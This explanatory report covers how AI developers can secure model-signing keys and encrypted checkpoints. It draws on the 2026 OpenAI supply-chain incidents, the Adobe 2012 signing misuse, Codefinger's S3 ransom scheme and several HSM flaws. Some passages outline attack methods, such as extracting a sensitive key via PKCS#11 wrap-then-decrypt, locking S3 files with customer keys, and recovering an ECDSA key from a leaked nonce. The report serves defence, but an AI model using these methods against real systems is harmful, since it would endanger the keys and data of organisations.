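1. The company signs the model's manifest.
2. It sends a hash of the signature to a timestamping authority, an independent service.
3. The authority adds the current time, signs the hash and the time together, and returns the result.
4. The company publishes this timestamp with the model.
5. The customer's software checks both signatures and confirms that the time falls within the key's period of validity.

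The genuine model then still passes in 2034. The altered model fails because the thief can obtain only a 2029 timestamp for it. Customers have to trust the timestamping authority, since anyone who stole its key could backdate a timestamp. For keyless signatures, Sigstore's public log can provide similar evidence of when a model was signed.

Timestamps do not expose a forgery made while the stolen key is still valid. If the company knows when the theft happened, it can tell customers to reject signatures with later timestamps. Microsoft could not have given a theft date for its 2016 key. A model developer in the same position would have to withdraw trust from every signature made with the key, use its release records to identify the genuine models, and sign those again. If it had used one key for everything, it might have to re-sign all 320 models.

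## OpenAI's two exposures of signing certificates in 2026

In the spring of 2026, malicious open-source packages twice exposed keys that OpenAI uses to sign apps such as ChatGPT for Mac to possible theft. OpenAI found no misuse of a key in either case. Neither of its statements mentions a key for signing models, but a developer that signs models in an automated workflow runs the same risk.

OpenAI mostly uses the word "certificate" to include the private key that belongs to it, which a thief would need to sign anything.

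### A malicious package in the signing workflow

Axios is a free library that programs use to request data over the web. Developers download it more than 100 million times a week from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On March 31, an attacker published two malicious versions. The lead maintainer, quoted in Solar Designer's *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), said the attacker had got into his computer through a deception that involved a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues at Google's Threat Intelligence Group attribute the attack to a financially motivated group linked to North Korea.

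OpenAI signed its Mac apps in a workflow on GitHub Actions, a service that runs build and release tasks automatically. According to *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (OpenAI, 2026), the workflow downloaded and ran one of the malicious versions of Axios. It had access to the certificate used to sign ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser and two forms of the coding tool Codex, as well as the material needed for Apple to approve them.

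OpenAI concluded that the malware had "likely" not taken the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the workflow loaded the certificate. It published no timings, so outsiders cannot check this. The company treated the certificate as compromised anyway, hired a forensics firm and signed new versions of the apps with a new certificate.

OpenAI blamed a misconfigured workflow. The workflow referred to one of its components by a floating tag, which the component's maintainer can move to newer code at any time, instead of a commit hash, which fixes one exact version. It also set no minimum age for new packages, so it could install a release that was only minutes old.

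Requiring package releases to be at least one day old before installation would probably have prevented the incident. The first malicious version appeared after midnight UTC, and people were discussing the attack on a public security mailing list about seven hours later. Pinning the component's version is less certain to work, because the component may still download the latest version of some other package. However, a minimum age delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception, and it depends on other people installing the new release first and noticing the problem.

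### Two employee devices and the code repositories

On May 11, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, an open-source collection of tools for web development. The malware stole credentials from computers that installed it and used those credentials to spread to other packages. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the project behind the SLSA format for build records, reports more than 170 affected packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

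The malware also reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers accessed some of the internal code repositories those employees could open and took "only limited credential material". The repositories held signing certificates for several of OpenAI's products, but OpenAI does not say whether the stolen credentials included signing keys. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* refers to "stolen certificates", which goes further than OpenAI's statement.

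| | Axios, March 31 | TanStack, May 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the malware ran | The workflow that signed Mac apps | Two employees' devices |
| Signing material within reach | The certificate and Apple approval material for Mac apps | Keys for Mac, iOS, Windows and Android apps |
| What the attackers took | "Likely not" the certificate | Some credentials; OpenAI does not list them |
| Misuse that OpenAI found | None | None |

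After the March incident, OpenAI began phasing in a minimum package age across the company. Neither device had the new settings yet, which OpenAI says would have blocked the download. The Mac certificate exposed in May was apparently the replacement from April. Five days after the first deadline for updating their apps, Mac users learned they would have to update again.

### Why revocation took a month

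OpenAI announced the first exposure on April 10 and scheduled the old certificate to be revoked on May 8. For the second exposure, the period before revocation ran from May 13 to June 12. Only Mac users had to act. OpenAI re-signed its other apps with new certificates and told Windows and iOS users they did not need to do anything.

Apple's *Developer ID certificates* explains that a Mac app signed with a revoked certificate can no longer be installed, and that installed copies no longer open. Those copies therefore can't update themselves. *Apple Remote-Kills Long-time Developer’s Apps* describes a 2020 case in which a developer's apps stopped working after a revocation, and macOS warned users that the software "will damage your computer". Immediate revocation would have had a similar effect on everyone with an older version of ChatGPT for Mac.

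A month's delay would have been reckless if a thief could have used the key freely. The main safeguard was notarization, a malware scan that Apple runs on apps distributed outside its App Store. If Apple finds no known malware, it issues a ticket for the app. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, macOS by default requires both the developer's signature and Apple's notarization. A thief with OpenAI's key could sign a fake ChatGPT app but would still have to submit it to Apple.

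OpenAI worked with Apple to block new notarizations under the old certificate. Existing apps already had their notarization tickets and kept working, but macOS would block a new fake app unless the user deliberately overrode the warning. OpenAI promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw signs of misuse.

A thief might still have had a fake app notarized in the days between the exposure and the block. Apple keeps a record of the software notarized under each developer's key, according to its *Notarizing macOS software before distribution*. OpenAI reviewed its own record and found nothing unexpected. The malware scan alone would have been weaker evidence, because an app can pass it with no malicious code and download the code afterwards, as in a case Apfelpatient reports. Blocking the old certificate did not depend on Apple recognising malware.

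### What an HSM would have changed

An HSM would have helped most in May. A non-exportable key cannot sit in a code repository, so the attackers could have taken at most the credentials for the HSM. If the HSM's records contained no unexpected signatures, OpenAI could have cancelled those credentials and kept its certificates, and Mac users would not have needed a second update. Apple's system allows signing keys to be kept in hardware. Duo Labs' *macOS notarization, hardware backed code signing keys and Sparkle code signing issues* describes signing a Mac app with a key stored on a YubiKey, a small hardware token.

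The benefit of an HSM in March is less clear, because the malware ran inside a workflow that had permission to sign. The HSM would have stopped the malware from copying the key, but not from requesting a signature on a fake app while the workflow was logged in.

Adobe suffered this kind of misuse in 2012. It kept its signing keys in HSMs at secure sites, and a build server could request signatures from a signing service but had no other rights over the keys. Attackers broke into another Adobe machine, moved from there to the build server and used that right to get two malicious programs signed. Adobe confirmed that the private key never left the HSM, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th*.

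According to iTnews' *Hackers raid Adobe, compromise certificate to sign malware*, the server did not meet Adobe's own configuration standards, and Adobe discovered the breach only when it found the two programs. It shut down the signing service, which stopped the attackers from signing, and set up an interim one.

Adobe was also able to limit the damage to its customers. US-CERT's *Adobe Releases Security Bulletin About Code Signing Certificate* (2012) announced that the revocation would apply only to code signed after July 10, 2012, so customers could keep using software signed earlier. A dated revocation like this requires trusted timestamps and a reliable date for the first misuse.

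### Limiting what the signing service will sign

A signing service that runs separately from the build workflow and uses as few outside packages as possible can refuse a request even when the login is valid. In OpenAI's March incident, Axios ran in the same workflow that handled the certificate. With a separate service, the malware in Axios could have submitted a file for signing but could not have changed the service's rules.

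If Adobe's service had required two people to approve each file's hash, the attackers would also have had to deceive or impersonate both of them. This rule suits models better than apps, because a team that releases an app every day may approve requests out of habit, while a developer that publishes 40 models a year has fewer than one a week to examine.

The approvers also need an independent source for the hash. If they copy it from the build workflow, an intruder in that workflow can show them the hash of an altered file. For ordinary software, SLSA suggests that a second party build the same source code on separate machines and compare the results. Nobody will retrain a frontier model to check a hash, since one run can cost tens of millions of dollars and a second would probably not produce identical weights.

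A model developer can instead compare the hash with that of the checkpoint its safety team tested. If engineers later compressed the weights, the developer can repeat the compression, a much less compute-intensive step, on a separate machine. The two results should match if the compression software always gives the same output for the same input. Neither check would detect tampering from before the safety team received the checkpoint.

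Rate limits are much weaker protection for models. They would have hindered the TanStack attackers, who published 84 package versions in about six minutes. But Adobe's attackers apparently needed only two signatures, and someone who wants to pass off an altered model needs only one.

A public log of signatures reveals misuse only if the developer checks it against its own list of releases. TanStack had no alert for unexpected releases of its packages and learned of the attack from an outside researcher, about 20 minutes after the first malicious versions appeared. Both workflow runs that published them had failed. An alert for any package published by a failed run would have caught them within minutes, according to SLSA, although a more careful attacker could have avoided causing the failures.

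### Valid provenance for malicious packages

TanStack's release workflow proved its identity to npm with a short-lived token from GitHub, much as a workflow does in keyless signing. TanStack's *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) explains how the attacker took over that identity without stealing a publishing key. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated check ran it before anyone had approved it. The code left altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used.

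Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, legitimate change, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered files, and the malware in them took the identity token from memory and published directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed.

Linsley and the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* both confirm that npm accepted the packages under the release workflow's trusted identity. The packages also had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how they were built. SLSA reports that these records had genuine Sigstore signatures and correctly named TanStack's repository and release workflow. The records were accurate because the malicious packages did come from that workflow.

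The fake Axios release was easier to spot than the malicious TanStack packages. SafeDep's *axios Compromised* found that it came from the maintainer's personal account and matched no published source code, whereas the previous version had come from the project's GitHub workflow. A customer who accepted only packages with provenance from the expected workflow would have rejected the fake Axios release but installed the malicious TanStack packages. After March, OpenAI had also started to deploy software that checks the provenance of new packages, but the minimum package age was the better defence against the TanStack attack.

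Some news reports said the TanStack records met SLSA's Build Level 3, but SLSA puts npm's provenance at Level 2. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and authenticated records. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build cannot plant files in another's cache or reach the signing secrets. SLSA says a Level 3 service would have prevented this attack. The project has an interest in blaming the build service rather than its own standard, but Linsley's account supports the claim, because the attack needed both the shared cache and access to the token. SLSA also acknowledges that an attacker who controls code inside a trusted build service can still produce valid provenance.

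A hijacked workflow is about as dangerous to a model publisher with keyless signing as with an HSM. Linsley criticises npm's arrangement because it has no review of each release, so any code in an approved workflow can obtain a publishing token. A publisher that uses keyless signing should therefore put signing in a separate workflow, let no outside code run there, and have people approve each release before the workflow can obtain its token.

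### Recalling a signed model

If an intruder does get an altered model signed, the developer has to recall it from people who have already downloaded it. Apple can do this for Mac apps. Its *Protecting against malware in macOS* describes "revocation tickets" for malicious apps, including those Apple had notarized. Macs regularly check for new tickets in the background and refuse to open the listed apps.

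Apple can do this because it controls the operating system. Open weights have no equivalent. People can load them with many different programs, including on computers with no internet connection, and none of these programs has to check whether the developer still approves the model. A developer that offers the model only through its own servers has a far easier task because it can replace the files itself.

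Withdrawing a model from a download site stops only new copies, and even that can take time. TanStack could not remove most of its malicious packages itself, because npm does not let publishers delete packages that other software depends on. It had to ask npm's security staff to remove them, and Linsley estimated that this gave people hours more in which they could install the malware.

The developer could also publish the hashes of bad models for customers' software to check against. This would catch exact copies, but compressing or fine-tuning a model changes the hashes of its weight files. Apple has a similar problem with modified malware, and supplements its lists of known files with rules that detect variants. A comparable rule for models would have to detect the weights after every common kind of conversion.

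Customers' willingness to cooperate with a recall depends on the reason for it. Most people who have unknowingly installed a tampered model will want to replace it. But if a genuine model turns out to be useful for building weapons, the people most likely to misuse it have good reason to keep it. Revoking its signature would not stop them, because the weights work just as well without one.

For cooperative customers, a developer could make approval expire. It might sign a new list of approved models every week, and customers' servers would load only models on a list from the past seven days. A recalled model would stop loading within a week, although a server that had already loaded it would keep running it until the next restart. Someone would have to carry the list to servers without an internet connection. If the developer failed to publish a list on time, its customers' servers would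 not load genuine models either.

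## Lost and withheld keys: an election and a ransomware campaign

Losing access to a key can also cause damage, because an owner without the only key to an encrypted file can't read it. In 2025, an association of cryptographers lost an election result this way, and criminals withheld keys from companies to demand ransoms. Nobody has reported losing model weights like this, but a developer that encrypts its checkpoints could lose access to them if the key were lost or withheld.

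### An election nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) runs several of the main cryptology conferences. In October and November 2025, its members voted online for three directors and four officers. They used Helios, an open-source system that encrypts each ballot in the voter's browser and adds up the votes while they are still encrypted.

Three members of the election committee acted as trustees, and Helios needed all three to decrypt the totals. Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* reports that two of them did their part of the decryption after voting closed, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his private key. The association declared the election void and held it again from November 21 to December 20.

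Each trustee in such an election picks a secret number and publishes a public key calculated from it. Helios combines the three public keys into one, which the voters' browsers use to encrypt the ballots. The matching private key is the sum of the three secrets, though nobody ever calculates it. Each trustee uses their own secret to produce a partial result, and the three partial results together give the totals. If one secret is missing, the other two trustees cannot narrow down the sum at all.

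Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira had warned in *REACTIVE* in 2024 that this design is "even more fragile" than a single key, because losing any one of the secrets prevents the count. When the association adopted Helios, it was worried about insiders. Haber, Benaloh and Halevi (2010), in *The Helios e-Voting Demo for the IACR*, considered them more likely to attack than outsiders, partly because the association's officers often stand for election themselves. Because all three trustees were required, no two of them could secretly read members' votes.

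heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. That is a defensible choice for an election, which the association could repeat in a month. It would be a poor one for the key to a checkpoint that cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

For the second vote, Michel Abdalla replaced Yung, who had resigned as a trustee. The association also promised clearer written procedures and a system in which any two of the three trustees can decrypt the result. Helios does not offer this itself, according to the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), although modified versions do. Benaloh and colleagues describe a simple workaround, in which three trustees sit around a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two trustees then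 have all three keys between them.

### Threshold sharing

Shamir's secret sharing, which Azure Managed HSM uses for its recovery file, achieves the same result without copying whole keys. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The software picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives the holders the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line, and its height at x = 0 is the secret. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line can be drawn from a single point to any possible secret. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around. To require three holders, the software uses a curve that three points determine.

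Suppose each holder has a 5 percent chance of losing their share, independently of the others. A three-of-three scheme works only if all three keep their shares. The probability of that is 0.95³, or 85.7 percent, so the scheme fails 14.3 percent of the time. A two-of-three scheme fails only if at least two holders lose their shares. The probability that exactly two do is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.71 percent, and the probability that all three do is 0.05³, or 0.01 percent, for a total of about 0.7 percent.

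The last column of the table makes the same assumption about theft, with a 5 percent chance that a thief obtains any given share.

| Shares needed | Chance of losing the key | Holders who must collude or be robbed | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 3 | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2 | 0.7% |
| 2 of 4 | 0.05% | 2 | 1.4% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

Under these assumptions, the association's change makes a lost result about 20 times less likely and a theft of the key 58 times more likely. A three-of-five scheme makes both loss and theft less likely than two-of-three does, but the owner has to find two more reliable people. Microsoft's two-of-four example for Azure almost eliminates accidental loss but makes theft more likely than the other shared schemes do.

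The real risks are higher because holders do not fail independently. One fire can destroy two shares in the same building, and one manager can pressure two employees. Benaloh and colleagues point out that trustees typically all use the same software, so a single flaw could expose or destroy every share.

### Key ceremonies

Organisations usually create an important key at a key ceremony, a scripted meeting where witnesses watch the holders generate the key and receive their shares. The plain Helios method needs only about a dozen lines of code, which a knowledgeable trustee can read on the spot. Threshold methods without a central dealer are harder to check because the trustees have to exchange secret values over several rounds. Benaloh and colleagues write that even an expert may be uncomfortable reviewing the code during the ceremony, and many trustees just press the buttons they are told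 to press.

The same paper describes how two dishonest trustees out of three could take over a key in one published threshold protocol, even though decryption was supposed to require all three. The combined public key is the product of the trustees' public values, K₁ × K₂ × K₃. A dishonest trustee who goes last waits to see K₁ and K₂, privately creates a key pair with the public key K, and publishes K ÷ (K₁ × K₂) as K₃. The product is then K, and only that trustee knows the private key. The attackers also have to invent matching shares that pass the honest trustee's checks. A common defence is to make each trustee prove that they know the secret behind their public value. The dishonest trustee cannot do this because they calculated K₃ from the other public values instead of from a secret.

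An AI developer can avoid this problem by generating the key inside one HSM and splitting only the key that protects its backup, but the developer then has to trust that HSM. In either case, the ceremony should end with the holders recovering a test file. This test would have exposed the missing election key only if Yung had lost it before voting began.

### Codefinger's ransom demands

In January 2025, Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* described a criminal group it called Codefinger that locked companies out of their own files in Amazon S3. Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, had found two victims. The Stack's *AWS warns over "large number" of native SSE-C encryption incidents* suggests the problem was wider.

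The group used stolen or accidentally published AWS login credentials that could read and write the victim's files. It then used an S3 feature, available since 2014, that lets customers supply their own encryption keys. S3 encrypts a file with the key in the customer's request and then discards the key, so anyone reading the file must send the same key again. Codefinger had S3 rewrite the files, encrypted with a key only the group knew, set them to be deleted within seven days and left a ransom note.

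AWS could not recover the files because it had never stored the key. Its log contained only an HMAC, a kind of fingerprint of the key that can confirm a correct guess, but a 256-bit key has far too many possible values to guess. The feature worked as designed, and AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* (2025) stresses that the attackers did not exploit a vulnerability in the AWS service.

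A limit on outgoing bandwidth would not help against this attack, because S3 can encrypt a file while copying it within its own systems. To lock a 2-terabyte checkpoint, the attacker has to send only a 32-byte key and some short requests.

### Permissions and backups against ransomware

Halcyon calls the data loss permanent without the attacker's key, but this is true only if no other copy survives. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) notes that victims could restore their data if they had turned on versioning, which makes S3 keep the old version when a program overwrites a file. An intruder who can also delete old versions, or change the rules for deleting them, can prevent this recovery. It is safer to keep a backup in a separate account, where no credential on the training cluster can alter it.

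Narrower permissions would also have limited the attack. A data loader doesn't need permission to write training data, and a program that saves checkpoints doesn't need permission to change deletion rules. If the developer has encrypted its checkpoints with a KMS key, an intruder can't make S3 read and rewrite them without permission to use that key. The intruder might still overwrite the checkpoints with junk, which is another reason to keep versions. AWS also recommends temporary credentials, which are useless to a thief once they expire.

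AWS has blocked files encrypted with customer-supplied keys in new buckets (S3's storage containers) since April 2026, except in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to its *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ*. It made the same change to existing buckets, but only in accounts that had no files encrypted this way. An earlier victim that still had locked files would therefore have kept the old setting.

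AWS's *Blocking or unblocking SSE-C for a general purpose bucket* identifies s3:PutEncryptionConfiguration as the permission that can turn SSE-C back on. A developer should not give this permission to the programs that handle checkpoints. Blocking SSE-C doesn't stop other methods of attack, such as downloading files, encrypting them elsewhere and uploading the result. For a large checkpoint, that takes longer than using SSE-C and creates much more traffic for the developer to notice.

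### Checkpoints without their wrapping key

A developer can also lock itself out of its own checkpoints. If one wrapping key in a KMS protects all of them, deleting that key makes every checkpoint unreadable, including any backups that are copies of the same encrypted files.

Cloud companies therefore delay deleting keys. AWS requires a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default. Google Cloud has the same default, according to *Destroy and restore key versions*, and lets an organisation enforce its own minimum. An administrator can cancel the deletion during this time, but nobody can use the key. Any program that tries to use it gets an error, which should alert the developer to the mistake.

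This warning works well for a dataset that programs read every day, but a finished model's checkpoint may go unread for months, so the waiting period could pass without an error. Google Cloud advises first disabling the key, which can be reversed at any time, and watching for failures, for a whole quarter if a quarterly process might need the key. The developer also needs its own list of which checkpoints depend on which key, because AWS KMS does not record what it has encrypted.

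Cached data keys can hide the problem during training, because they work without the KMS. A program could keep saving checkpoints with a cached key, and all of them would become unreadable once that key was gone from memory. If the developer notices while the job is still running, the program can save the weights again from the GPUs' memory under a new wrapping key.

Keeping a private copy of the wrapping key may not be enough to recover the data. AWS lets customers import their own key material, but KMS ties everything it encrypts with a symmetric key to that KMS key's metadata. AWS warns that if the KMS key is deleted, a new one made from the same material cannot decrypt the old data. If the customer deletes only the imported material and keeps the KMS key, importing the same material again restores access.

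Backups of a customer's own CloudHSM cluster protect against hardware failure, but they can also preserve deleted keys. KMS tries to remove a deleted key from the cluster but not from its backups, so a restored cluster may still contain the key. A developer that wants to destroy a key permanently also has to delete the backups that contain it, and those backups may hold other keys the developer still needs.

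### Outages and copies in other regions

A key can also be intact but unreachable. Cloud outages happen, including the one that ended Microsoft's manual key rotation. If the KMS goes down during training, the job can continue with the data and keys already in memory, but it may not be able to open the next shard or save a checkpoint. If a server also fails during the outage, the job cannot load its last checkpoint to restart. Assuming a price of $2 per GPU-hour, 10,000 idle GPUs cost $20,000 an hour, or $160,000 for an eight-hour outage.

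The data loader can prepare for a KMS outage by unwrapping keys in advance. If a job reads 100,000 one-gigabyte shards over 60 days, one day's supply is about 1,700 data keys, or 53 kilobytes. A thief who copied those keys from memory could decrypt 1.7 percent of the training set, which may be an acceptable risk if it lets the job run for a day without the KMS. The program that saves checkpoints needs a similar arrangement.

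A multi-Region key gives the developer a second place to decrypt its files. It also protects against hasty deletion, because AWS will not delete the primary key until all its replicas are gone, and the primary's waiting period starts only then. The developer also has to copy the encrypted checkpoints to the other Region and give the programs there permission to use the replica. Each replica gives an intruder with a stolen identity another place to request decryption.

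### Recovery drills

Shares and backups can disappear unnoticed because people rarely use them. If each holder in a two-of-three scheme has a 5 percent chance of losing their share each year, and nobody checks, the chance that the key is unrecoverable after ten years is about 35 percent. If the holders test their shares every year and replace any that are missing, the ten-year risk falls to about 7 percent.

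A useful drill ends with a working model. The team restores the HSM or its replacement in another location, using only the backup and the minimum number of key-share holders. It then decrypts a checkpoint, compares its hash with the recorded one and loads the weights. Holders should take turns, because otherwise the same two people might succeed every year without anyone noticing that the third has lost their share. The team should also time the drill, since a backup that takes a week to restore is little help during a one-day outage.

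### Losing a signing key

Losing a signing key is usually much less serious. In April 2025, Kali Linux, a free operating system for security testing, announced that it had lost access to the key that signed its software updates. Nobody had stolen the key, so its old signatures were still trustworthy. The project froze its updates for several days and created a new key, which almost every user had to install by hand.

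An AI developer that lost its model-signing key would be in a similar position. Customers could still run its models and verify existing signatures, but the developer could not sign another release until it had a new key that customers trusted. If a company certificate authority had certified the lost key, the developer could issue a certificate for a replacement.

When customers have to replace a key by hand, an attacker could also send them a false one with the same explanation. Kali published a checksum for the new key file, but for anyone who already trusted the keys of the several Kali developers who had signed the new key, those signatures were better evidence that it was genuine.

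These differences justify different backups. A developer needs several well-tested ways to recover the wrapping key for its checkpoints. It can reasonably keep no backup of an everyday signing key, as long as it can recover the root key that certifies a replacement, because each extra copy could be stolen. It should also save the public key outside the KMS, since new customers will need it to check old models. According to Google Cloud's *Key version states*, a public key can be downloaded only while its key version is enabled.

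## Flaws inside hardware security modules

Backing up an HSM requires exporting its keys in encrypted form, and on some devices researchers have used the export function to read the keys. They have also taken over an HSM from its host server, calculated private keys from public ones, and extracted a key by measuring a chip's emissions.

### Wrapping a key and then decrypting it

Programs usually communicate with an HSM through PKCS #11, the interface that Sigstore's signing tool uses. A program refers to a key by a handle, a kind of reference number, and the device checks the key's stored attributes to see which operations are allowed. *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens with Tookan* (Steel, 2011) summarises the protections in the standard. An owner can require a PIN and can also mark a key as sensitive, which should stop it from leaving the device in plaintext, or as unextractable,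 which should stop it from leaving at all.

Two other attributes can defeat the "sensitive" mark if a single key has both. One allows the key to wrap other keys (encrypt them for export), and the other allows it to decrypt data. A program can have the device wrap a sensitive key with this key, then decrypt the result as if it were ordinary data. The device does not identify the decrypted bytes as a key, so it returns them in plaintext. Both requests are valid, and an intruder needs only permission to make them.

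An AI developer could accidentally create this weakness by using the same HSM key and encryption method both to decrypt a training set's data keys and to wrap the backup of its model-signing key. An intruder who controlled the data loader and found the backup file could then have the HSM decrypt the signing key.

Researchers first found such attacks in abstract models of the standard and had to try them by hand on real devices, according to *Secure your PKCS#11 token against API attacks!* (Bortolozzo, Marchetto and colleagues). The team then automated the work with Tookan, a tool that learns what a device allows, searches for a series of permitted requests that reveals a protected key, and tries it on the device. *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues, 2010) tested 17 commercial tokens, mostly USB devices and smartcards. Nine were vulnerable,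 and the other eight resisted but had severely restricted functions. Some faults were cruder than the wrapping attack. One let any logged-in program get sensitive keys by asking for them.

The same paper gives a secure configuration that needs no new cryptography. It limits the combinations of rights that a key can have:

| Type of key | Wrap keys | Unwrap keys | Encrypt data | Decrypt data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
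| Made in the device to protect other keys | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Made in the device to protect data | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Imported | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Imported keys need their own rule because an intruder might import a key they already know. If that key could wrap others, the intruder could export a protected key under it and decrypt the result on their own computer. If imported keys could decrypt data, the intruder could import a second copy of a wrapping key and decrypt with it. The team tested the configuration in a software simulator, so the owner of a real HSM has to check whether the device can enforce it.

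### The 2019 attack on a commercial HSM

Careful settings do not help if an intruder can run code inside the HSM. In 2019, Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana, researchers at the hardware wallet maker Ledger, showed that this was possible on one commercial model. Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* does not name the manufacturer. Surdhar (2019) writes in *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability* that Thales/Gemalto had disclosed working with Ledger and had fixed the flaws.

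The HSM was a card inside an ordinary server. Bédrune and Campana assumed that an intruder controlled the server but had no credentials for the HSM. An intruder who had taken over a developer's release server would be in at least as strong a position, since that server usually also holds a PIN for the HSM.

The researchers found 14 vulnerabilities, most of them by automatically sending the HSM malformed requests. At least one let them run their own code on the device without logging in. The HSM used a version of Linux from 2009, and its main program ran with full privileges, so a single error in it could expose everything. The researchers didn't have to open the case and never triggered the tamper protection.

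The researchers obtained every secret key on the HSM and, according to the conference abstract for *Everybody be cool, this is a robbery* on InfoconDB, administrator credentials as well. The HSM encrypted its stored keys with a single key that code running on the device could retrieve. The researchers could also alter the random number generator to make new keys predictable. If an owner suspected a theft and generated new keys on the same HSM, the thief might therefore have been able to obtain those too.

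An HSM should install only firmware signed by its manufacturer, but an error in the verification also let the researchers install a modified version with a backdoor. CERT-EU (2019), the computer security team for the EU's institutions, stressed that a later update would not remove the backdoor.

The manufacturer published firmware updates for all the flaws. According to Ledger's *Improving the old fashioned bank security standards* (2019), the researchers had reported the flaws about a year before the talk. The updates would protect an HSM that had not been compromised before its owner installed them. If an intruder might already have compromised it, the owner would need to replace both the device and its keys.

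This was one model from one manufacturer, and Ledger cautions that security may vary widely between products. It adds that HSMs are expensive and usually sit in secure locations, so independent researchers seldom test them. The shortage of published attacks is therefore weak evidence that other models are safer.

Surdhar, then chief security officer at Thales's competitor Entrust, argued that his company's HSMs were not vulnerable. He said Entrust's PKCS #11 software runs on the server and translates each request into a simpler command for the HSM, so a memory error in that software would not directly expose the keys. He also said the HSMs reject unsigned code and older firmware with known flaws. These are Entrust's claims about its own product, but keeping complicated software away from the keys is a sensible design.

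### ROCA and RSA keys that outsiders could calculate

An attacker needed only the public key to exploit ROCA, a flaw that researchers disclosed in October 2017, whereas the 2019 attack required control of a server.

An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers. Anyone who can find the two primes has the private key, which is infeasible if the device chose them well. A software library from the chipmaker Infineon took a shortcut. Each prime had the form

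p = k × M + (65537<sup>a</sup> mod M)

where M is the product of the first several dozen primes or more, depending on the key's length, and only k and a varied. There were still far too many possible primes to guess, but a method devised by the mathematician Don Coppersmith can recover a prime from partial knowledge of it, and this structure supplied enough.

The structure also makes these keys easy to identify. Both primes are congruent to powers of 65537 modulo M, so their product is too. An ordinary RSA key almost never has this property. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) reports that a laptop can check a key for it in microseconds.

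They estimate that breaking a 2048-bit key would take one processor core at most 100 years, and half that on average. The work is easy to split among cores, so 1,000 cores would need about 18 days on average. A criminal might not go to that effort for an ordinary employee's login card, but the signing key of a major AI developer would be well worth it.

CRoCS, the Czech research group that discovered the flaw, estimated that it affected at least tens of millions of devices. Its *ROCA* (2017) lists smartcards, security tokens and other secure chips. Tokens from other brands contained the same library, according to CRoCS's *Public disclosure*, so avoiding the Infineon brand was not enough to avoid the flaw.

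Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu released updates, but these did not strengthen keys that the flawed software had already made, so owners had to generate new keys and get new certificates for them. Estonia's national identity cards contained the weak chips. The country blocked the cards on November 3, 2017 and began issuing new certificates nationwide, according to *ROCA: Return Of the Coppersmith Attack* (2017). Officials had found no identity theft.

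### A private key equal to four

In October 2026, a researcher found even worse keys at eMudhra, the Indian certificate company whose root certificates Microsoft has been removing. Greig (2026) reports in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that the private keys of eight intermediate certificates were trivially weak. A private key of this type should be a random 384-bit number, but one was the number 4, and others were 56 and 115.

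eMudhra said it had generated the keys in HSMs certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026). The evidence so far suggests that the problem arose in the key ceremony. *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a script generated each key properly, then wrapped, unwrapped and re-imported it as a rehearsal for moving keys to other data centres. This left two objects with the same label but different contents, and eMudhra issued its certificates for the re-imported ones. The company had not yet established why the contents changed.

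Nobody noticed for 18 months that the private keys were tiny numbers, and the certificates passed two independent audits. The private keys never left the HSMs in plaintext, so nobody could inspect them, but the public keys were enough to reveal the problem. An elliptic-curve public key is a fixed point on a curve multiplied by the private number, so anyone can calculate the public keys for 1, 2, 3 and so on and look for a match. The staff could also have compared the public key in each certificate request with the one the HSM had first generated.

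According to Kumar's *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (2026), two of the eight certificates were for authorities that certify code-signing keys, so an attacker could have made malicious software appear to come from a trusted publisher. A model publisher that relied on such an authority would face the same danger, even if its own signing key was sound.

### EUCLEAK and the chip's emissions

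EUCLEAK, disclosed in September 2024, also involved Infineon's cryptographic library, but the keys themselves were strong. The chips leaked information about them while signing.

Each ECDSA signature uses a new secret number, k. If h is the hash, d the private key and r a public number derived from k, the device calculates

s = (h + r × d) ÷ k

and publishes r and s. Anyone who learns k can rearrange this to find the private key: d = (s × k − h) ÷ r. With small invented numbers, if h = 4, r = 3, d = 7 and k = 5, then s is 5. Someone who knows k can calculate (5 × 5 − 4) ÷ 3 and get 7. As with secret sharing, real devices use far larger numbers and wrap-around arithmetic.

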